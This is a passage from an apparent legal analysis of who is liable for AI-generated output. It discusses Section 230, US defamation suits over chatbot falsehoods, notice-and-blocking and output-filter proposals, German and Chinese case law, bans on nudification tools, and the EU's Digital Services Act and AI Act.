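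The user is more plausibly a provider when the prompt supplies the accusation, for example by asking for a press release that calls a neighbour a thief. Goldman has suggested that courts may end up treating the user and the model as some kind of co-creators. The statutory definition includes anyone responsible "in part", so the developer can also be a provider. Jess Miers, another law professor, thinks it is hard to justify liability where a developer took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got round them. That is a reason to find the developer not at fault, which a court can do without Section 230.

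A developer cannot predict every answer a chatbot gives, so one could try to treat the chatbot as a separate speaker. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) reports Volokh's objection that immunity for the developer would then leave the defamed person with nobody to sue. It also reports Miers's view that chatbots reflect their developers' editorial choices and are not autonomous actors.

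Developers can also compare a model to the algorithms that recommend posts on social media. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably stretch Section 230 as far as possible, and that some had already excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". But appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. The Second Circuit protected Facebook's recommendations in 2019, while in 2024 the Third Circuit let a claim proceed over a video that TikTok had recommended to a child. Recommendation algorithms also choose among posts that people have already written, whereas a model generates new text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond picking or digesting content and would not be protected (quoted by GZERO Media).

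Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, agrees with Gorsuch. He told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Neither man's comment binds a court, and Cox was speaking 27 years after the law passed. But their view fits the law's words "in whole or in part" better than the developers' arguments do, at least when the model itself added the false statement.

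However, a deployer, such as a shop that puts another company's chatbot on its website, could argue that the developer is "another" provider and that the shop merely carries the developer's words. The argument weakens if the shop wrote instructions that shaped the answer. If the argument succeeded, the developer would be the only company left to sue.

### What courts have decided so far

The ruling that bears most directly on generated text is *Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors said they had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. Scammers had allegedly used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates further text and images from an advertiser's message. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the language was Meta's creation, even though the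 tool would not have produced it without the scammers. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the claimants alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread ads that scammers had written.

In June Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case anyway, because federal securities law bars state-law suits of this kind over false statements that led people to buy shares. The investors' argument that Meta helped to write the ads had defeated its Section 230 defense, but it also brought the case within that bar. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the March ruling could deny protection to anything new that a model writes but still protect text it copies word for word. That reading is plausible, but the ruling was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, who had to assume that the investors' allegations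 were true.

Seeborg also considered what a company knows when software does its checking. He thought that even a quick look at the ads would have raised suspicion. Meta answered that its review was automated, so no person had looked. Seeborg called this response "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software and so could not claim ignorance. Goldman objects that the judge never asked when a machine "knows" something, or whether automated review amounts to wilful blindness. If scanning a conversation counts as knowing what is in it, a developer that scans millions of conversations would know far more than one that scans none, and without Section 230 it would have no protection from the consequences.

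In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), another ruling from the same federal district, a website kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate users' posts. This is consistent with *Bouck* because the AI in *Ryan* was evaluating other people's content.

Cases about chatbots and image generators are still at an early stage. In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned their photographs into sexual images. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, saw the case as a possible test of Section 230. xAI has also sued one of its users, while claimants elsewhere argue that the company is responsible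 for what Grok makes (The Next Web, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In August Crowell & Moring still considered it an open question whether Section 230 protects products that transform or summarise content.

Some claims avoid this question. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that courts have let suits over a product's design or safety features proceed without applying Section 230, even where other people's content played a part. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company's complaint is about what the agent did, not about something it published. A claim that a model helped someone make a weapon is harder to classify, because the help consists of information. The victims would probably argue that the developer released a dangerous product without adequate safeguards.

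### Repealing the section or excluding AI

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230. Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it. Hawley still calls for repealing the whole section. Brown, writing in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that a blanket exclusion would be a mistake, because responsibility depends on the product, its safeguards and the user's prompts. She fears that smaller companies in particular would decide that the legal risk was too great. But excluding AI would not by itself make a company liable. A claimant would still have to prove her case and could lose on other grounds, as the investors in *Bouck* did after getting past Section 230.

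Senator Marsha Blackburn went further on 18 March 2026, when she released a nearly 300-page draft called the Trump America AI Act. Its Title III takes up a proposal by Senator Lindsey Graham and would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Another part would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care. Roll Call (*AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*) and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (*Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230*, 2026) described it as a discussion draft not yet formally introduced. Congress has passed neither her draft nor the exclusion for AI.

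Repeal would probably affect hosts more than developers. If model output already falls outside the section, developers have little protection to lose. A website full of users' posts would lose both subsections, including the protection for moderating in good faith, and Title III does not replace them. Courts would have to choose again between *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont*. They might well reject *Stratton Oakmont*, which was one trial judge's decision, but until they did, a service that moderated posts would again face a risk of liability that an unmoderated service avoided.

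### When the company makes the content

Congress gave services immunity partly so that they could look for harmful posts without increasing their liability. AI developers face a related problem. The music publishers suing Anthropic used the company's own filters as evidence of what it knew. A developer that expects its safety tests to be used in the same way may run fewer of them or write less down.

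The penalty in *Stratton Oakmont* was different, though, because moderating moved Prodigy from the more lenient standard for distributors to the stricter one for publishers. A developer whose model composed the false sentence does not become more of an author by filtering other sentences. If it tests the model, it loses only the ability to claim that it did not know, and that claim helps only under rules that depend on knowledge.

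Wilkinson's concern about volume applies in part, since no developer can read every answer its model gives. But a developer can test and change the one model that produces all those answers, whereas AOL had to deal with separate posts by different people. Over-removal also does less damage, because a chatbot that declines to repeat a claim doesn't silence a user the way deleting a post does, although its readers may miss something true.

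Immunity is hardest to justify when no one else has done anything wrong. Zeran could in principle have sued the person who posted the advertisements. Someone who types a man's name into a chatbot and receives a false accusation has done nothing wrong, so immunity for the developer would leave the man without a claim against anyone. If a scammer asked for the false text, the scammer is also at fault, though the victim may never find him.

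A legislature could instead protect developers when they look for problems, while leaving them responsible for their products. Subsection (c)(2) does something like this for hosts, and the EU also protects hosts that investigate voluntarily. According to the Daily Journal article, (c)(2) probably cannot protect a model's own output, because its wording assumes that a service is moderating other people's content, so developers would need a new provision. Its drafters would have to decide what happens when a developer finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway. Keeping every test result out of court would hide the best evidence against the developer in that case, so the protection should cover testing but not ignoring the results.

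## Notices about what a model generates

If Section 230 does not protect what a model writes, ordinary defamation law applies, and in the United States liability depends largely on what the company knew. A developer rarely knows of a particular false accusation until the accused person complains. Some scholars have therefore returned to the rule that Chief Judge Wilkinson refused to impose on AOL in 1997, under which a company's duty to act begins when it receives a complaint.

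### Volokh's notice and blocking

The law professor Eugene Volokh worked out the best-known version of this duty in 2023, after a chatbot invented a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R. and attributed quotations to publications that had never printed them. He proposed notice and blocking, under which a developer that learns of a specific false statement must stop its model from repeating it. He set this out in a series of blog posts, including *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* on The Volokh Conspiracy.

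An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A private person usually has to prove only negligence. Nobody who designs a chatbot knows that it will accuse R.R. of a crime, so at first he cannot show actual malice. Once he writes to the company and points out that the quotations are not in the publications and that no record of the prosecution exists, someone there knows about the false accusation. Volokh argues that if the model keeps accusing him, the company is like a reporter who hears from the subject of a story that it is wrong and prints it without checking.

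Volokh suggests that the company could leave the model unchanged and add code that checks each answer before the user sees it. The code would compare the answer with a list of assertions to block, and staff would add an entry for each justified complaint. The filter would sometimes block harmless sentences about R.R. or miss the accusation when it was reworded, but the law would require only reasonable steps. Volokh would make the company prove that even such a filter was impossible, and he doubts that a company whose model does well on the bar exam could do so.

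He also limits the duty so that a company need not find out who is right when its model accurately reports a credible source's allegation and the subject disputes it. This removes much of the difficulty Wilkinson saw in AOL checking complaints, because a developer can search for a newspaper article and see whether it exists. Some users could get round the filter, but that matters less here than with instructions for writing malware, because the damage to R.R. comes from an employer or neighbour who types in his name to learn the truth and has no reason to evade the filter.

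The finished article, Volokh's *Large Libel Models*, calls notice and blocking "loosely similar" to takedown under the DMCA. But notice and blocking has none of section 512's formal safeguards, because it is only a reading of what "actual malice" already means. If a politician with a real conviction persuaded a company that its model had invented the conviction, there would be no uploader to send a counter-notice, and readers would not know that anything was missing.

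*AI free speech and fitting LLMs into existing law*, from the James Madison Institute, a think tank, proposes making notice a condition of liability instead of evidence of fault. The victim of a false accusation would have to send the company the exact prompt and output, explain why the claim is false, and show concrete harm. The company would be liable only if it then failed to act within a reasonable time, and not if the user had asked for the accusation or supplied it. Unless all these conditions were met, Section 230 would protect the output. This would leave private people worse off, since they can now sue for negligence without complaining first. Requiring the exact prompt is also unrealistic, because a victim may hear of the accusation from a customer who closed the chat window weeks ago.

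### What notice did in the American suits

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the developer had received no notice. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts of the complaint that he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it first replied that it could not open documents. After several more attempts, it described a different case, in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Nobody had made that accusation. Riehl established this within an hour and a half, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), and he never published the claim.

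Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. She found that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings about errors, could not have taken the output for fact, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm. She also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had argued that the company was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would invent things, but Cason answered that treating this general knowledge as negligence would amount to strict liability.

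Georgia law barred Walters from punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. Asking for one would have removed that obstacle but probably not the others, since the only person who read the claim already knew it was false. On negligence, Cason relied on unrebutted expert evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

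Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is closer to Volokh's scenario because he complained several times. The Delaware Superior Court's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out his allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at this stage. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagged Google and its chief executive, and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters, which reached Google's legal department. His claim concerns 22 statements that Google's AI produced after those letters, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

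Google objected that the complaint did not describe what the letters contained. Judge Meghan Adams let the case proceed on 24 July 2026. She thought the letters might have listed the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that these people might have done nothing while the statements continued. That would be evidence of actual malice. She distinguished *Walters* partly because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output was probably false.

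At trial Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that the particular people responsible for the statements acted with malice. A letter in the legal department's files may not prove what the engineers knew. This gives a company a reason to keep complaints from its engineers, unless courts treat a failure to pass them on as recklessness. The chatbot supposedly generated an admission that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Adams would not disregard the figure before the parties had exchanged evidence, but it is weak proof because it comes from the system whose reliability Starbuck attacks.

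The 22 statements also show that a table of blocked sentences can miss new false claims. On 14 August 2025, Google's AI produced false accusations that Starbuck had committed sexual misconduct and lied about military service. On 17 October, it produced a story in which he had shot a man in the leg. A filter that blocked every accusation from August would have missed the shooting story because the alleged crime was new.

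A business that is not a public figure may not need a notice. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google over AI-generated claims that the contractor was facing legal action. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the company alleged that Google's AI had confused it with other firms that were in legal trouble. Google's autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" when people typed the company's name. A complaint about the AI's statements might not have led anyone to correct the suggestions.

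If the court treats Wolf River as a private party, the company can win by proving negligence and loss, and any earlier complaint would serve only as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A letter enclosed with Wolf River's March 2025 complaint, which put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, did matter to the procedure. A defendant has only a limited time to move a large case from state to federal court, and in January 2026 a federal judge held that Google had acted too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

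### Blocking a claim instead of deleting a file

A host can respond to a takedown notice by deleting a file, but a developer usually has no file to delete, because a language model generates each answer from its weights. The same question can produce different answers on different days. If no newspaper ever printed the accusation about R.R., the developer can't find it in the training data either.

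The quickest response is an output filter. A filter that looks for exact words is easy to build, but it misses paraphrases. Feng notes in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* that a single instruction is enough to get round a filter for copied text. Such a filter also cannot detect a false statement, because it compares the output with an original. A filter that looks for R.R.'s name near the word "embezzlement" catches more accusations, but it also blocks the news that he has written a book about embezzlement and true reports about another man with the same name.

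A better filter would use a second model to read any answer that contains a listed name and judge whether it repeats the accusation. Rewording the accusation would then be much less likely to get it past the filter. This should add little computation, because the second model would read only a small share of all answers. Volokh's expectation that language technology could do this was reasonable in 2023 and is even more reasonable now. The remaining problem is the legal one of how broadly to define the accusation. If the filter blocks only "R.R. embezzled money", the model could still invent tax fraud, but if it blocks every crime, it would also hide a genuine conviction in later years. One workable compromise is to let the model mention crimes by a listed person only when it can cite a page that reports them, and to have the second model check that the page does report them.

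A developer can also change the model itself by training it further on examples of the correct answer or rewarding it for answers that people judge better. Another method is machine unlearning, in which engineers try to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. Feng describes this as an emerging field and leaves open what it will mean for liability. Unlearning is harder for invented claims than for copied material. A near-copy of a photograph depends on pictures in the training data, which engineers can try to make the model unlearn, whereas a false accusation may come from the model's general tendency to complete patterns. Retraining without the photograph would remove its influence if no other copies remained in the data, but no developer would retrain a frontier model for one picture.

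These measures also differ in how long they last and where they work. Starbuck first complained about Bard, which Google merged into its Gemini products in February 2024. A correction trained into an old model may not carry over to the next one, while a list of blocked claims can be used with any model. But the list works only where the developer runs it, and Feng notes that companies often use the same underlying model with different filters in different products.

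A notice rule for generated output must define what the developer has to prevent. Takedown law largely avoids this question because the thing to be removed is a particular file. The EU's highest court faced a version of the question for social networks in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), which Feng discusses. It held that a court's order may cover posts substantially similar to the one already found unlawful, so that users can't escape it by altering a few words. Feng criticises the ruling for leaving too little room to judge each case on its facts.

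### German courts and the need for knowledge

In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a search company directly responsible for its autocomplete suggestions, but required the injured person to show that the company had learned of the violation. Once it knew, the company had to prevent the same violation in future. This duty resembles notice and blocking, and it applied to text that the company's own software produced.

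Feng wants to keep this approach for generative AI. He argues that the system, rather than the provider, produces the unlawful output, so the provider is at fault only if it fails to take the care the law requires. What it must do depends on whether it knows of a specific infringement. Knowledge includes cases where the illegality is so obvious from the facts that the provider should have seen it. A human must have made the legal judgment, because Feng doubts that a model can. He would also protect providers that voluntarily search for unlawful output by not counting the searches alone as knowledge, which would have helped Anthropic in the lyrics case.

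The duties depend on how much control the company has. A company that runs a public chatbot would have to act on complaints from injured people and from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports deserve priority. A company whose service is designed in a way that makes infringement especially likely might have to look for it without a complaint. A developer that only supplies its model to other businesses, or publishes the weights, would have no duty to act on notices. Feng reasons that the businesses decide what the model is for and can add their own filters.

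That exemption is the weakest part of the scheme. If thirty companies build the same model into their products and it accuses a man of fraud in all of them, he must find and notify all thirty, while the developer, the only one able to correct the model, can ignore him. The exemption makes more sense for published weights, because the developer cannot correct the copies. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers could forward the complaint to the thirty companies with very little effort.

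Two regional courts have gone further than Feng would. The court in Kiel held a portal directly liable for false information about a company, which the portal had compiled automatically from official publications, without requiring that the operator knew of the error. Feng objects that this would force providers to check every output, which might be technically impracticable and would cost too much.

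A Munich court ruled on 28 May 2026 that Google's search summaries are its own content, so Google cannot use the liability protection for hosts or search engines, according to the headnotes to LG München I (2026). The judges noted that the summary accusing the publishers began with "Yes" and went on to list warning signs. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the court also reasoned that victims of machine-made falsehoods would have no legal remedy if courts treated the summaries like search results. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to DW, the court rejected this because the summary could be understood on its own and gave no hint that it was unreliable. Cason had reached the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT's warnings, but her case involved one experienced reader who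 had seen them and doubted the answer.

The publishers first sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, and Techdirt reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) that Google did not respond appropriately. But the court did not base its liability theory on the letter. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), Vetrugno calls the falsehood ordinary but the liability theory unusual.

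Munich and Volokh differ less in practice than in theory, because the publishers won an interim injunction and not damages. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Google to repeat the claims, and each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention for members of the management. The order works like a notice that a judge has already checked. Google must pay 80% of the legal costs, but it faces the large penalties only if the claims reappear. If German courts extend the theory to damages for the first false statement, developers would face much harsher liability, and Techdirt's worry that some chatbot companies would leave such countries would become more plausible. Google has said it will appeal.

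### China's "necessary measures"

Chinese law has a more flexible rule than takedown. Under the Civil Code, an online service that receives a valid notice must take the "necessary measures", which depend on the kind of service and what it can control. Whether this rule applies to AI is disputed, because a 2023 regulation defines companies that offer generative AI as service providers but makes them responsible as producers of content.

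Two courts have treated image services differently. The Guangzhou Internet Court held one liable because it had no complaint channel, risk warnings or conspicuous labels on its pictures, and had not taken technical steps to avoid generating images substantially similar to the claimant's work. The Hangzhou Internet Court, whose judgment a higher court upheld, ruled that a platform has no general duty to review prompts in advance and shares liability only if it is at fault for a specific infringement.

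The Hangzhou platform still lost. It let users train small add-ons to its main model (LoRA models) on pictures they uploaded, and share them. One add-on reproduced Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The main model alone did not produce him from the prompt "Ultraman", but with the add-on his features appeared consistently, and any other user could use it. Feng reports that this raised the platform's standard of care so far that it could be liable without a notice. The reasoning ties the duty to predictability, because a platform can foresee the output of a tool built to draw one character, though not what an unknown prompt will produce.

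In *Copyright Infringement Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Platforms*, Xiong (2025) argues that courts should treat AI platforms as service providers and apply the existing safe harbour by analogy. He reasons that a platform does not hold a picture before generating it, cannot decide what it will contain, and delivers it to one user, who may or may not publish it. He compares this to a search engine answering a query. He would treat a platform as knowing of infringements in advance only if it steers users towards infringing prompts or could prevent the infringing output with its existing technology.

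Xiong is sceptical of copying the measures video sites use, because those sites compare uploads with a reference file, while a model makes a new picture each time. He also thinks that nobody can yet trace an output to particular training data, so a notice should not oblige a platform to delete material from its dataset. The platform might have to alter the model's parameters, but only where a specific prompt reliably produces the infringing content. Otherwise it should label disputed output and give users a proper way to object to a complaint.

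The test of reliable reproduction is useful beyond China. It separates a fault that engineers can find and check from a single bad answer that nobody can repeat, and a complainant can often show that a fault recurs with a few screenshots. The test suits the photographer from the four test harms, whose picture may come out whenever someone types its title, but it suits Starbuck poorly because the model kept inventing different crimes. The analogy with search also works better for pictures requested by name than for false statements. A search engine points to a page that someone else wrote, which is what the Munich judges found missing. A label warning of a possible copyright dispute does little for the photographer if users can still download the picture.

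### Removing sexual images or banning the tools

Legislators have tried both a notice-triggered duty and a ban for nonconsensual sexual images. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers both real photographs and AI-generated images. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Victims are much better placed than people with defamation claims, because the deadline is fixed and they do not have to prove that the platform was at fault.

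But the duty applies to an image on a website, not to the program that made it. A user can generate a different picture of the same woman a minute later, and she has to find each image before she can report it. The EU has instead banned the tools. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to its AI Act has prohibited AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones. Minnesota's ban took effect on 1 August 2026. It covers products such as xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

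Grok became the most important test case for these rules before any of them bound xAI. Around the start of 2026, X, Musk's social network, released an image-editing feature that runs on Grok. The Minnesota office cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that average rate of about 270,000 a day, Grok would have produced more than half a million more in the 48 hours that a platform now has to deal with a single request.

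If the 48-hour rule had already applied, it would have covered images that users posted on X, one request at a time. It would probably not have covered a picture that a user saved and sent to the victim's classmates through a private messaging app. It also would not have given xAI a legal reason to test the feature before launch, although the company might have worried about the cost of handling so many requests. Under a ban like Minnesota's, the first such image could put xAI in breach, so the company would have had to check before launch whether its editor would undress people.

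Minnesota's legislators passed their ban on 7 May 2026 by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. A federal judge refused a temporary order against the law on 31 July and a longer-lasting injunction on 4 September. The judge took xAI's wait of almost three months before suing as a sign that it did not fear irreparable harm. The judge also found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply", and noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. Neither ruling is a final decision on whether the law is valid.

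A ban in advance is easier to justify here than it would be for defamation. To block false accusations before anyone complains, a developer would have to know the truth about everybody its users might ask about, whereas to stop its model from undressing people in photographs, it only needs to recognise the request or the resulting picture. The developer can't tell whether the person consented, but users lose little if the model refuses to do this to any real person's photograph. The ban burdens general-purpose editors, which must distinguish nude images from swimwear advertisements, and their filters will sometimes get this wrong.

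Victims still need the 48-hour rule even when the tool is banned. A ban does not take down images that are already online, and people with modified copies of open-weight models can go on making new ones.

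## The European Union: notice for hosts, risk assessment for the largest services and models

The European Union imposes both notice-triggered and proactive duties, often on the same company. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a website that stores its users' posts is not liable for an illegal post until it learns that the post is illegal. A very large website must also look for the risks that its service creates, even if nobody has complained. The AI Act places proactive duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Compensation for victims depends mostly on other laws, including a new directive on defective products.

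### What a host has to know

Article 6 of the DSA protects a host from liability for information that a user provided and asked it to store. The host loses this protection if it has actual knowledge of illegal content and does not act "expeditiously" to remove or block it. For damages claims, it also loses protection if it fails to act on facts that make the illegality apparent, a standard close to American red-flag knowledge. As under the DMCA, general awareness that some users store illegal material is not enough to remove protection. According to the preamble in the text that the Council of the EU adopted, running a search function or recommending posts does not by itself give a host specific knowledge of illegal content.

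Article 16 requires every host to offer an easy electronic way to report an item. Anyone can use it to report any kind of illegal content, whereas a DMCA notice must come from the copyright owner or its agent. The sender explains why the item is illegal, gives its exact web address and their own name and email address, and confirms a good-faith belief that the report is accurate. The notice gives the host knowledge of that one item only if the illegality is plain enough. A report of a pirated film will usually pass this test. A report that a post falsely accuses someone of fraud often won't, because the host would first have to find out whether the accusation is true.

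A host must decide on every notice, even a weak one, in a timely, diligent and objective way, tell the sender what it decided and, if it removes the item, give the uploader its reasons. These are regulatory duties, so an authority can fine a host that ignores its notices up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, even if the host never becomes liable for any post. Under the DMCA, a host that ignores a notice only loses a defence. Under Article 18, a host must also promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

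Article 8 rules out any general monitoring obligation, meaning a duty to check all the content on a service for illegality. Courts can still order a host to remove or block specific items and, since *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, later posts that repeat an unlawful one in slightly different words.

Under Article 7, a host does not lose its protection "solely" because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith. If it uses automated tools, it should take reasonable steps to ensure they are reliable. Moderating therefore does not by itself expose a host to liability, as it did Prodigy in *Stratton Oakmont*. It can still lead to liability, however, because the preamble lists a host's own investigations among the ways it can gain actual knowledge. If a moderator finds an obviously illegal video and leaves it up, the victim has a claim she would not have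 had against a host with no moderators.

### How active a host can be

Article 6 is for companies that handle other people's information, so the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has had to decide how much a company can do with that information and still count as a host. In *Google France* (2010), trade mark owners including Louis Vuitton objected that Google let advertisers buy their brand names as search keywords. The Court held that a host's role must be neutral, meaning "merely technical, automatic and passive", which points to a lack of knowledge or control of the data. Charging for the ads was not enough to make Google's role active, but helping to write them or choose the keywords might be.

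In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court held that eBay would lose its protection if it had helped sellers by promoting particular offers or improving how they looked. It could also lose protection if it knew facts from which a diligent business should have realised that an offer was unlawful. That standard is stricter than the one in the Vimeo rulings in New York, which did not require a host to investigate a mere suspicion.

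The Court was more lenient in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). It held that YouTube did not become active by indexing videos automatically, recommending them to users or using technology to detect infringing ones. The difference between the last two cases seems to depend on whether the company's work gave it knowledge of, or control over, the particular item. Software that treats every upload alike usually does not provide that knowledge or control.

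Article 6 covers only information that a user provided, and Recital 18 excludes information that comes from the service itself. Article 6 therefore does not cover a criminal record that a chatbot invents. The Munich court reached the same result for Google's search summaries. An AI company may still qualify as a host for some activities, such as storing files that users upload or running a gallery where they publish pictures.

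### *Russmedia*: a fast removal that was not enough

In December 2025 the Court of Justice decided in *X v Russmedia Digital* that the protection for hosts does not limit duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A user of a Romanian classified ads website had posted an ad that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* reports that the company removed the ad within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it and kept it online. A first court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court overturned the award because the company was only hosting what a user had posted.

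Russmedia had done everything a notice rule would require, but the Court of Justice held that it shared responsibility with the advertiser for the personal data in the ad, partly because its terms let it use the ads for its own commercial purposes. Russmedia must therefore identify ads that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, before it publishes them. It must check that the advertiser is the person in the ad or has that person's explicit consent, and otherwise refuse to publish. It must also take security measures to make it harder for other sites to copy these ads.

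Lawyers disagree about how large a change this is. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces’ Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) describes the result as strict monitoring before publication and a departure from long-standing case law. MediaLaws' *Online platforms’ liability and the processing of sensitive data* describes the measures as targeted and proportionate, and so compatible with the ban on general monitoring. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) accepts that Russmedia was jointly responsible for the data but calls it a logical jump to conclude that the company must check every ad in advance. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had suggested that an operator with a neutral, technical role might escape liability.

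The website must look only for ads with sensitive data, but it can find them only by examining every ad, which in practice is close to general monitoring for one kind of content. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) treats the relationship between GDPR duties and immunity as one of the judgment's main subjects. The Court was interpreting the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, but the relationship should be much the same under the DSA, because the DSA has taken over the directive's hosting rules almost word for word and also leaves the GDPR unaffected.

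The reasoning may matter to AI developers because a developer has much more control over how its model processes personal data than Russmedia had over a stranger's ad. The GDPR also requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate. A man whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal could rely on that rule without proving that he had notified the developer. *Russmedia* does not settle how much checking the developer would owe him. A website can review an ad before publishing it, but a chatbot generates its answer as the user reads it, and no developer can verify every fact about every person its users might mention.

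### Risks the largest services must look for

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. At least once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services. These include the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public security, and harm to public health, children and people's mental well-being. The companies must consider how their recommendation algorithms, moderation, advertising and data practices affect these risks, and how outsiders might manipulate their services. They must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request.

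The company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It might redesign a feature, test an algorithm, verify users' ages or label deepfakes. Independent auditors check its compliance every year, at the company's expense.

The duty applies without a complaint or knowledge of any particular illegal item, so it can exist alongside Article 8. A video site can estimate how far its recommendations spread terrorist videos by studying samples, without checking every upload. But the company writes its own assessment and chooses from a wide range of measures, so an authority will often find it hard to prove that it did too little. It is easier to prove that a company skipped the assessment. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before launching them on the network in the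 EU. To assess them properly, X should have asked before launch whether people would use the image editor to undress others in photos.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first such designation for an AI chatbot, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), the resulting duties start in January 2027 and include risk assessments, audits and data access for outside researchers. OpenAI will also have to assess the effects of the advertising it is introducing in ChatGPT.

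The Commission counted people who use ChatGPT to search the web, but most conversations with it may not involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and has left the status of the chat function open. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess that function anyway, because Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems". This reading is reasonable because search answers and ordinary answers come from the same model and can contain the same false accusation.

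The choice of label may also affect liability. The DSA defines a platform as a kind of host, so the platform label would have carried a safe harbour, as *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out. The position of search engines is less certain. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) observes that the DSA does not assign them to any of its three protected categories, which are carrying traffic, making temporary copies and hosting. The preamble does list search engines among the services that can qualify, depending on how they work technically. The label matters less in most disputes about a chatbot, because even as a platform OpenAI would have had protection only for information that its users provided, not for a false accusation that ChatGPT made up.

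### What the AI Act requires of developers

The DSA applies to a model only through a service that people use, while the AI Act regulates the model itself. Article 53 requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and what it found, and to give the firms that build on the model the information they need. The company must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models need not provide the documentation unless their models are among the most advanced.

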